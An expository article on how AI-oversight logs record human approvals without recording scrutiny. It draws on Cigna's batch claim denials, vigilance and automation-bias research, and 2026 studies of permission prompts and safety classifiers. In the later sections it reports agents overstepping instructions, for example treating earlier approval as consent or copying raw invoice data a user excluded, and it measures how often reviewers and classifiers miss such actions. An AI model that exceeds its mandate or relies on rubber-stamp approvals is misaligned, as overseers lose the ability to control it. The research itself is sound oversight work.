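# Recording how much scrutiny stands behind each human approval in AI oversight

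## What an approval record says and how much it proves

Human oversight of AI systems relies largely on approvals. An approval is a person's recorded decision to accept an AI system's output, which may be an action it is about to take, a piece of code, an answer or a label. Companies log these decisions, partly to show auditors that a person was in charge, and developers train new models on some of them. The usual log entry holds a name, a time and a yes or no. A yes is recorded the same way whether the reviewer spent twenty minutes on the item or clicked without reading it.

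### Batch sign-offs at Cigna

A well-documented case comes from American health insurance, though the software involved is far simpler than today's AI. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), a process at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers. Cigna listed the diagnoses for which it would pay for each test or procedure, and software compared incoming bills with the list. If the codes did not match, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims, to be denied as "not medically necessary".

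Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and regulators expect that doctor to look at the patient's records. Former Cigna employees said the company's doctors signed denials in batches without opening any files, and one put the pace at fifty denials in ten seconds. Company spreadsheets showed that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials over two months of 2022, or about 100 hours in total.

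One of the denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician who had filed a claim for a $350 vitamin D test. The letter carried the signature of a medical director to whom internal records attributed roughly 60,000 denials in a single month. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so most wrong denials, however many there were, would have stayed on file looking the same as correct ones.

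Cigna told the reporters that their work was "biased and incomplete" and that its doctors did not reject claims unexamined. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", that matches billing codes against published coverage policies. According to Cigna, the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. The company said PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and its denials make up less than 1% of all claims. In a fact sheet, Cigna added that the process automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that medical directors review those whose codes don't match.

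Cigna's reply to the reporters after publication is fair on several points, but none of its four objections, as ProPublica listed them, concerned the 1.2 seconds. That figure is an average over batches, so a few claims may have been properly reviewed. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little here, because a machine proposed a decision, a person signed it, and the patient received something that looked like a doctor's judgment.

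Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. Cigna promises in its plans that a medical director will decide what is medically necessary, and it argued that it kept this promise because doctors operate the process. The court rejected a reading under which an algorithm decides "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

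A court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, but they remain unproved. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The two sides were still taking depositions in August 2026, when they agreed on a new timetable in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Briefing on whether the case may go ahead as a class action now runs until March 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

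### Gates and training data

AI pipelines use human approvals in two ways. At a gate, an approval allows an action, such as running a command or adding new code to a product. Approvals also go into training sets, where a model learns from them to produce more of whatever people accepted.

An AI agent is a program in which a model takes actions by itself, such as reading files, running commands or sending messages. The simplest gate on these actions is the permission prompt. Before an action that might do damage, the agent shows the user what it is about to do and waits for a yes or a no. Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic, long did this by default for every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that users have to click so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

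The company has since moved away from the practice. New sessions on its individual and team plans have run since August 2026 in a mode where an automated classifier vets each action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The prompts return if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Large business customers at first had to turn the mode on themselves.

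Code also has a slower checkpoint, the pull request, which is a proposed change to a code base that waits for review before anyone merges it. The reviewer sees the removed and added lines side by side and can comment or ask for changes before approving. Anthropic reports that research agents at the robotics company Nuro work overnight and leave finished pull requests for people to review in the morning. Approving a pull request takes the same kind of click as approving a permission prompt, even though the pull request may contain several thousand lines and the prompt may concern only one.

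Training data works differently. Most commonly, a labeler reads a question and two AI answers and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these picks, called preference labels, and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. They adjust it until the answers people picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the main model toward answers that score well. People never see most of those answers. A careless pick therefore misjudges one pair and also slightly shifts the score of every similar answer.

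The two uses also differ in who relies on the approval. At a permission prompt, the person who clicked usually relies on it a second later. An engineer who trains a model on last year's labels may never have met the labelers and has only the file to rely on. That engineer benefits from provenance, the recorded history of who produced a piece of data, from what, how and under which conditions.

In the Cigna lawsuit, a difference in paperwork let the court separate batch denials, made through PxDx, from other denials. Cigna sends a distinctive letter with each PxDx denial, and it had no such letter on file for three of the plaintiffs. They could offer no evidence to the contrary, so the court concluded that their claims had never gone through PxDx, and they lost part of their case.

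If a company stores the agent actions its users accepted and later trains on them, a quick click at an approval prompt both allows the action and becomes training data.

### A typical log entry

The example below shows roughly what the logs retain from a decision at a permission prompt. The values are invented, but the fields come from *Monitoring*, Anthropic's guide to the logs of Cowork, an agent in the company's desktop app.

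| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| user.email | reviewer@example.com | who |
| event.timestamp | 2026-11-03T14:22:07Z | when |
| tool_name | Bash | the kind of action, here a typed command |
| decision | accept | yes or no |
| source | user_temporary | how the decision came about, here a one-time yes |

The last field is useful because it often distinguishes a person's click from a standing rule, but Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes some limits. In an ordinary interactive session, the value "config" usually means that the software decided without a prompt, for instance because of a saved rule, a company policy or the session's mode, and the entry does not record the reason. If a developer runs the agent from another program, later actions that match a saved rule carry the same value as the original click, so the log can record one decision many times as that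 user's approval. If someone closes the prompt without answering, the log records a rejection.

The record has no field for how closely the person looked at what they approved. The closest measure is an optional trace, off by default, of how long the agent waited for an answer. A long wait may mean that the person was reading carefully or that they were away from their desk.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, asks for somewhat more. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises companies to log the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation, the decision, any escalation and, ideally, the reviewer's reasons. It also warns that sending every action to a human produces "rubber-stamp approvals". If a company follows the logging advice but ignores this warning, its rubber-stamp approvals will still have complete, well-formed log entries,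 and only a short gap between the two timestamps or a blank reasons field might reveal them. AWS sensibly suggests periodically checking the figures for signs of reviewer fatigue, but this tests the workflow and adds no evidence of how carefully a reviewer considered any single approval.

### How much an approval proves

Scrutiny means how thoroughly a person examined an item before deciding, measured by how likely the examination was to reveal a fault. Someone who stares for an hour at a command in a language they cannot read has given it very little scrutiny, despite the effort. An approval given with little or no examination is a reflexive approval, or rubber stamp.

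We can calculate how much an approval proves from three numbers. The catch rate, c, is the share of faulty items that a reviewer rejects. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of sound items that the same reviewer rejects. The third number, p, is the share of all items that were faulty before review.

A faulty item ends up approved if the reviewer misses it, which happens to a share p(1 − c) of all items. A sound item ends up approved unless the reviewer wrongly turns it down, which gives (1 − p)(1 − f). Everything approved belongs to one group or the other, so the chance that an approved item is faulty is

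p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

This is Bayes' rule applied to an approval. Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are faulty (p = 2%) and reviewers never reject a sound one (f = 0). Of 10,000 actions, half go to reviewers who catch 80% of faults and half to reviewers who catch 10%. The 10% figure is plausible, since paid testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands.

| Reviewers | Actions | Faulty | Approved | Faulty among approved | Share |
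|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate 80% | 5,000 | 100 | 4,920 | 20 | 0.41% |
| Catch rate 10% | 5,000 | 100 | 4,990 | 90 | 1.80% |
| Both in one log | 10,000 | 200 | 9,910 | 110 | 1.11% |

Careful review cuts the risk that an approved action is faulty to about a fifth of its original level. Careless review cuts it by only a tenth, so an action approved that way is nearly as likely to be faulty as one that nobody checked. Across the mixed log, 1.11% of approved actions are faulty, which overstates the risk for the careful half and understates it for the careless half. Someone using the log cannot tell which approvals were careless. If there were time to re-examine 4,990 approvals, choosing the careless half would cover all 90 of its faulty actions, while a random sample of the same size would contain about 55.

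The formula also shows that an approval proves nothing when c equals f. A reviewer who approves everything has c = f = 0. One who rejects a random 10% of items has c = f = 10% and may look more diligent on a dashboard, but 2% of the approved items are still faulty.

In these terms, Cigna's defence is mostly a claim about p. If a mismatch of codes nearly always means that the insurer does not owe the money, then few of the proposed denials are faulty, and signing them unread does little harm. That could be true, but the signatures are not evidence either way, because they would look the same whether the software was right 99% of the time or 70%.

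For the same reason, a scrutiny record would not by itself show how likely an approved action is to be faulty. AWS recommends stricter review for riskier operations, so a company that follows this advice sends its riskiest actions to its best reviewers. Suppose 10% of the actions in a risky class are faulty and the reviewers catch 80% of those. About 2.2% of the actions they approve will be faulty, compared with 1.8% of the routine actions that somebody barely glanced at. Anyone who reads a scrutiny field therefore also needs some idea of p, the share of actions that are faulty before review.

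### Why a no usually carries more than a yes

The same 10,000 actions produce 90 rejections, 80 from the careful reviewers and 10 from the others, so a rejection picked at random has an eight in nine chance of having come from a careful reviewer. For an approval, the chance is just under one in two. We would have guessed one in two without opening the log, so an approval is almost no evidence that somebody looked.

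A person who is not really looking has every reason to say yes, because a no stops the agent and often means somebody has to explain the problem or find another way to get the job done. The same incentive favors whichever answer is the default, even when that answer is a denial. At Cigna, a doctor could sign the software's denial with no effort, but paying a claim it had flagged would have required opening the file and giving a reason.

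Some rejections involve no examination, such as when a user closes a prompt without answering it. Preference labels have no default answer, because the labeler must pick one of two options. A careless labeler picks the better one about half the time by luck, so neither choice shows that the labeler was careful.

A rejection is evidence that somebody looked, but it doesn't establish that the action was faulty. If careful reviewers turn down even 5% of sound actions, only 160 of every 650 actions they reject, about a quarter, are faulty. These false rejections barely change the share of approved actions that are faulty (0.43% instead of 0.41%), but they make a rejection much weaker evidence of a fault.

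The overall approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully people review. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes so high a rate as a sign that many of them click reflexively. But careful reviewers also approve nearly everything when most actions are fine. In the worked example, they approve 98.4% of what they see, while careless reviewers approve 99.8%. Anthropic grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. That comparison helps only a little, because people may reject a plan that has no faults, for example when they want something else built. Neither rate measures how many faults users catch, which requires knowing where the faults were.

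### The question of a second field

Cigna already had a rough measure of scrutiny in the monthly scorecards that showed its medical directors how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. But the letters it sent out carried the signature without the speed, which was kept in a spreadsheet for managers. Nobody outside the company could connect the two until the spreadsheet leaked.

The obvious remedy is to add a field next to the approval bit that records how closely the reviewer looked. A user of the mixed log could then find the 4,990 weak approvals, and an engineer could give a reflexive label less weight than a considered one. However, the field is only as good as the estimate of the catch rate c behind it, and a catch rate describes a long run of decisions, while the log needs an entry for each one. Employers may also use such numbers to rush reviewers. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses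 Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), a former Cigna medical director said that the company tracked her review time and pushed her to work faster. Whether scrutiny should still be stored with the bit depends first on how often, and why, careful reviewers stop being careful.

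## Why reviewers' scrutiny falls

Psychologists have long studied people who look for a few faults among many sound items, such as radar operators, baggage screeners and radiologists. Using laboratory versions of these jobs, they have found several separate causes of a falling catch rate. The most important for approvals are time on watch, trust in a reliable machine, rare faults, repeated prompts and heavy workloads. All of them can affect a reviewer at once, but each depends on a different feature of the reviewer's situation, and a log could record these features.

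### Time on watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer they had been on watch, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Shalev describes Mackworth's test in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank white face, one step per second, and had to report when it skipped a step, which it did 12 times in 20 minutes. They missed many more skips after the first half hour and did not recover during a two-hour session. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of a book on tank crews, puts the loss of accuracy at about 10% in the first 30 minutes, with a slower decline afterwards.

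A half-hour break fully restored participants' performance. A phone call urging them to try harder also helped, but warning them in advance about a period of special danger made no difference.

Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and they still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, their usual tool, splits performance into two parts. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell a fault from a sound item, and the criterion is how much suspicion the person needs before objecting. We can compute sensitivity, written d′, from the catch rate c and the false rejection rate f:

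d′ = z(c) − z(f)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose a reviewer starts the day with c = 80% and f = 5%, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. If the reviewer merely becomes more reluctant to object, so that f falls to 1%, the catch rate drops to 56% while d′ stays the same. A manager might mistake this for progress, because the reviewer now sends back fewer sound items.

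Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, follow the dispute over why vigilance declines through 75 years of experiments. Two teams disagreed in 1963, one blaming a stricter criterion and the other a loss of sensitivity. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a sizable average loss of sensitivity. But according to Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the most recent studies consistently find a stricter criterion and more lapses, moments when the person isn't attending at all.

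The clock test resembles some kinds of AI oversight more than others, because its signal lasts only a moment, whereas a pull request stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and cancer screening. A 1977 report from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, also cites a critic who noted that close simulations of radar and sonar search, which are complex tasks, had never produced the classic decline.

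In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025), people tracked a target in a driving task while responding to some signals and ignoring others. Their attention declined within about 12 minutes, though the onset varied with the measure and with how fast the signals came. The vigilance research therefore applies better to someone watching an agent work live than to someone reading its code at their own pace.

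### Trust in a reliable machine

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it has usually been right. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated it in 1993 with a simplified flight simulator. Participants steered, managed fuel and monitored an automated system meant to handle engine faults. They missed far more of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it switched between high and low every ten minutes. The problem largely disappeared when monitoring was their only job.

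In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later experiments and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. An engineer who approves an agent's commands while answering email divides their attention in this way.

Automation bias is a closely related failure, in which a person accepts a machine's wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias among radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested grade that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to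 build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct grade.

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were staged, though, and few hospitals would keep a tool that erred on 30% of cases. The comparison also exaggerates the harm somewhat, because correct suggestions may have improved the radiologists' results in the left-hand column.

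A smaller study avoids this last problem by having people read the same scans with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in the brain. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 when they saw its false finding. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Thirty readings per group are too few to show that experts are immune, and the experts in Dratsch's study clearly were not.

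*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested people who were checking the work of AI agents. Some tasks contained a silent defect, meaning a fault that nothing on the screen indicated. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that directly followed a visible failure by the agent, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but if the effect is real, one success undid most of the caution that a failure had produced. Participants also often felt very confident after missing a defect, and seeing how the previous round had turned out did not make their confidence more accurate.

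Alberdi and co-authors argued in a 2009 conference paper that errors attributed to "complacency", a word that suggests the reviewer is to blame, often come from complex reasoning under uncertainty, which depends on the particular case, the operator's skill and the design of the tool. A long streak of approvals in a log therefore reflects the conditions a reviewer worked under and is poor evidence of laziness.

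### Rare faults

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to search for targets in simulated baggage X-rays and varied the share of bags that contained one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when that share fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it also appears among trained radiologists and airport screeners.

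People who rarely find a target seem to demand more evidence before reporting one and to give up sooner when they see nothing (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*). The rarity of each kind of target also matters. In a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item, players spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). A reviewer could therefore be good at catching an agent's common bugs and still miss a rare command that leaks a password.

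Reviewers may be able to find many of the rare faults they miss. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people who seldom find anything answer too hastily and can correct many of their errors if given the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

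Getting people to look properly has proved difficult. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing slower answers and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. Rewards help too, although in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rarity influenced people more than reward did.

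In AI oversight, reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of faults as agents improve. Suppose an agent's fault rate falls from 2% to 0.2% and, as a result, the reviewers' miss rate rises from 20% to 80%, the same fourfold increase as in the baggage experiment. Out of every 10,000 actions, the reviewers used to let through 40 faulty ones, and now they let through 16. The agent produces 90% fewer faults, but the number that reach the user has fallen by only 60%.

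### Repeated prompts

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. Unlike complacency, it doesn't depend on any opinion of the machine, so people stop noticing even prompts they have no reason to trust. In 2015 Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with further showings. Warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention better.

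People also respond less to an alarm after many false ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Permission prompts are especially likely to cause both habituation and the cry-wolf effect, because they look nearly the same each time and usually concern harmless commands. In code review, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) and *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) both report behavior that fits habituation.

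### Workload and the dispute over decision fatigue

The simplest cause is a lack of time. A reviewer who decides 120 items in an hour has at most 30 seconds for each on average. Load also changes what people decide. The economist Handel and co-authors compared the same emergency physicians' decisions at busy and quiet times. With similar patients, physicians admitted 28% more in their busiest tenth of working conditions than in their quietest tenth. They also ordered common tests more often and uncommon tests for specific conditions less often. Under pressure they took the easy and safe option of admitting the patient, whereas the easy option at a permission prompt is to approve.

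Employers can reduce reviewers' scrutiny further by setting productivity targets. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends removing targets that discourage scrutiny, such as those that reward high output. Cigna's monthly scorecards put similar pressure on its doctors.

Decision fatigue is a more popular explanation, but the evidence for it is much weaker. The theory is that making decisions is mentally draining, so later decisions are worse than earlier ones. The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole boards. Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011) found that judges were far more likely to grant parole early in the day or just after a food break, with approvals falling from 65% to nearly zero before a break. This result still appears in marketing such as Medicus Caps' *Your Surgeon Is 33% Less Likely to Recommend Surgery*, which calls the mechanism "universal".

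That reading holds only if the order of the cases was unrelated to their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in 2011 that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, tended to be heard last before a break. The magazine Success describes a later analysis in which scheduling alone could produce the same curve, even if the judge never tired. For example, if favorable rulings take longer, a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will mostly issue refusals then. Critics have mainly argued that the study overstated the effect, so a smaller effect may still exist.

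The underlying theory, ego depletion, has also done poorly in testing. It holds that self-control draws on a limited mental reserve. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested it on 2,141 people using a single preregistered procedure. The company Risely reports the pooled result on its blog as 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15, which is consistent with no effect.

The evidence from workplaces conflicts. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) used about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish medical helpline and reported that decisions became more cautious as the time since the last break grew. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, ran a much larger test on a Swedish helpline, with 231,076 calls to 174 nurses by Risely's count. They fixed their hypotheses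 and analysis before they saw the results.

The researchers compared nurses who had been working since the morning with nurses who had just arrived. Their shifts overlapped for part of the day, and calls during that time went to one group or the other essentially at random. The researchers also compared calls before and after breaks. Tired nurses showed neither of the predicted effects, which were falling back more often on their own most common rating and giving higher urgency ratings on average. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if tiredness made no difference as if it had the predicted effect.

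Andersson and colleagues allow that there may be weaker effects or effects limited to certain settings. A nurse also can't finish a patient's call with one click, the way a reviewer can approve a permission prompt, so their result doesn't prove that a tired reviewer is as careful as a fresh one. Still, it makes the number of hours someone has worked, by itself, a poor reason to discount their approvals.

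### When less checking is the better policy

Andersson and colleagues based their predictions on rational inattention, an economic theory in which attention takes effort and people use it only where it is likely to improve a decision. They assumed that attention takes more effort when people are tired. But a reviewer can have good reason to check less without being tired.

In the standard version of the theory, the catch rate of a reviewer who spends attention in the best possible way is

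c = r·e^(L/λ) / [r·e^(L/λ) + 1 − r]

where r is the share of all items that the reviewer rejects, L is the loss from approving a faulty item, and λ is the cost of attention. When attention is cheap compared with the loss, c is close to 100%. As attention becomes more expensive, c and the false rejection rate f both approach r, and an approval proves nothing once they are equal.

A simpler calculation shows when careful review is worth the extra time. Suppose the two kinds of reviewer from the earlier example catch 80% and 10% of faults, and a careful review takes two minutes longer than a quick click. If neither rejects sound items, careful review saves an average of p × 0.7 × L of repair time per item, where L is now the time it takes to repair the damage from a missed fault. With 2% of actions faulty, careful review is worth the extra time if that damage takes more than about 143 minutes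 to repair. If the agent improves and only 0.2% of actions are faulty, the threshold rises to about 24 hours. A quick click is the better choice for a command that renames a local file, but it would still be a bad choice for one that could delete a customer database.

The best policy for the reviewer may also be bad for everybody else. At Cigna, a doctor would have had to spend time to open a file, while a wrong denial harmed the patient.

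Even when quick clicks are the right policy for everyone, the log is misleading evidence if it doesn't show them. With 0.2% of actions faulty and a catch rate of 10%, only 0.18% of approved actions are faulty. That is lower than the 0.41% that careful reviewers achieved with the worse agent, but almost all of that safety comes from the agent. If an update made the agent ten times worse, so that 2% of its actions were faulty again, and reviewers kept clicking as before, the approval rate would fall only from 99.98% to 99.80%, and hardly anyone would notice. A company that cites those approvals as proof that the agent is reliable is arguing in a circle, because its reviewers approved quickly on the assumption that it was.

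### The context a record would need

Each cause of falling scrutiny points to a piece of context that a log could store with the approval.

| Cause | Context to store | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Time on watch | Position in the session and time since the last break | Most useful when the reviewer watches an agent live |
| Trust in a reliable machine | Recent streak of approvals and time since the last visible failure | A long streak suggests less checking, whether or not the trust is deserved |
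| Rare faults | Share of faulty items among those the reviewer sees | A very low share suggests a lower catch rate |
| Repeated prompts | How often this reviewer has seen the same prompt | The first showing is likely to get more attention than the hundredth |
| Workload | Decisions per hour | Sets a ceiling on the average time per item |

A company could work out most of this from logs it already has. Names, timestamps and decisions are enough to reconstruct sessions, streaks and hourly volume, and the prompt text would show repetition.

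The share of faulty items is harder to record, because a log of approvals doesn't show the faults that reviewers missed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking whether people disagree with an agent less often over time, but a decline could mean either that they have stopped looking or that the agent has improved. The share also depends on how items are sorted before they reach a person. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that when AI sorts mammograms by risk, some radiologists get a batch with many more cancers than usual, which may shift their threshold for flagging a mammogram. Similarly, a classifier that lets routine commands through and sends people only the suspicious ones raises the share of faulty items they see, so a company that changes its filter should record the date.

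## Approvals of AI agents' actions and code

Studies of radar operators, baggage screeners and radiologists apply to AI oversight only by analogy. In 2026, several groups studied the people who approve AI agents' commands and code.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

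The swapped prompt was a planted error, a known fault shown to reviewers to see whether they reject it. Experimenters know where the fault is, so they can measure the catch rate directly.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier behind Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%) and did equally well at any point in a session.

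The table applies the formula for the share of faulty items among approved ones to these catch rates. It again assumes that 2% of an agent's actions are faulty and that nobody rejects a sound one.

| Who checks | Catch rate | Faulty among approved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 2.00% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1.90% |
| All testers | 13.6% | 1.73% |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 1.67% |
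| Classifier | 89% | 0.22% |

Out of 200 faulty actions, reviewers like these testers would stop 27 and approve 173. Anthropic didn't publish the testers' false rejection rate, but it would have little effect on the share of approved actions that are faulty. If the testers also rejected 3% of sound actions, that share would be 1.79%.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that 110 commands got past both. If the testers had rechecked everything the classifier allowed, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

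### How far the result carries

The decline over a session is less certain than the average. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who click without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless testers from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap. Habituation probably explains some of the drop, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how much.

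The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. A developer whose database is at stake has more reason to read a command and a better idea of which folders matter, so 13.6% may be too low for real projects. On the other hand, it may be too high because the testers knew that someone was evaluating them and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many real faults are subtle.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. The experiment appeared in the announcement that made auto mode the default, next to a claim that teams using the mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, pointed out on his blog that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. The classifier does worse on harder material. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, sometimes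 because it treated an earlier approval as consent. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate, partly because the classifier didn't check file edits. These results weaken the case for the classifier but don't show that the testers were any more careful.

Anthropic examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the severity of any harm and whether the user had asked for it. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users had chosen their own mode. Anthropic had told them in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes systems, and users who followed that advice would have kept manual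 approval for the work where serious harm was most likely.

Two smaller experiments found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action.

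Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each to review, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe ones looked harmless by themselves. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv and, several steps later, asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer has to know how the agent made the file to see that the request is unsafe. Each of four groups of 20 got a different amount of help, ranging from a short description of the action to a "ledger" that linked the pending action to the earlier steps behind it.

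| Experiment | Faulty requests | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 13.6% | not published |
| Yan, every action needs approval | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Same, with the exact command details | 6 of 12 | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Same, with the user's instructions and a full log | 6 of 12 | 67.5% | 12.5% |
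| Same, with the linked ledger | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

The rarity of faults probably explains much of the gap, as in the baggage experiments, because Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among possibly dozens of good ones. Real agents are more like Anthropic's setup in this respect. The studies also differ in what counts as "faulty". In Yan's experiment, 88% of the group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people might welcome, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was traveling.

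Hossain's volunteers rejected more sound requests when they had better information, but they were also better at telling faulty requests from sound ones. Their sensitivity, d′, was about 1.3 with the short description and 1.8 with the ledger, and their median time was 16 seconds with the former and 33 with the latter. The groups were small, and the ledger's advantage over the plain log could be due to chance, but the gap between the short description and either fuller display is much larger. Some of what looks like carelessness at a permission prompt is therefore due to missing information, since even a careful person can't reject a violation that isn't on the screen.

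### Prompts, plans and standing rules in daily use

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%, which means the rejection rate had more than halved. Users may have grown more careless, but the agent also improved in those months, and some of the more cautious users may have switched to auto mode. The approval rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

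Users' reports about themselves are more mixed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 107 about permission requests. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most also said they vary their attention, with 77% looking harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. If so, a reviewer's average catch rate is a poor guide to any one approval. But people tend to overstate their own diligence. Nearly half of these respondents said they read carefully, while only about one in seven of Anthropic's testers stopped a clearly dangerous command.

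Claude Code can also write a plan and ask the user to approve it before starting work. Users reject 39% of these plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely than single commands.

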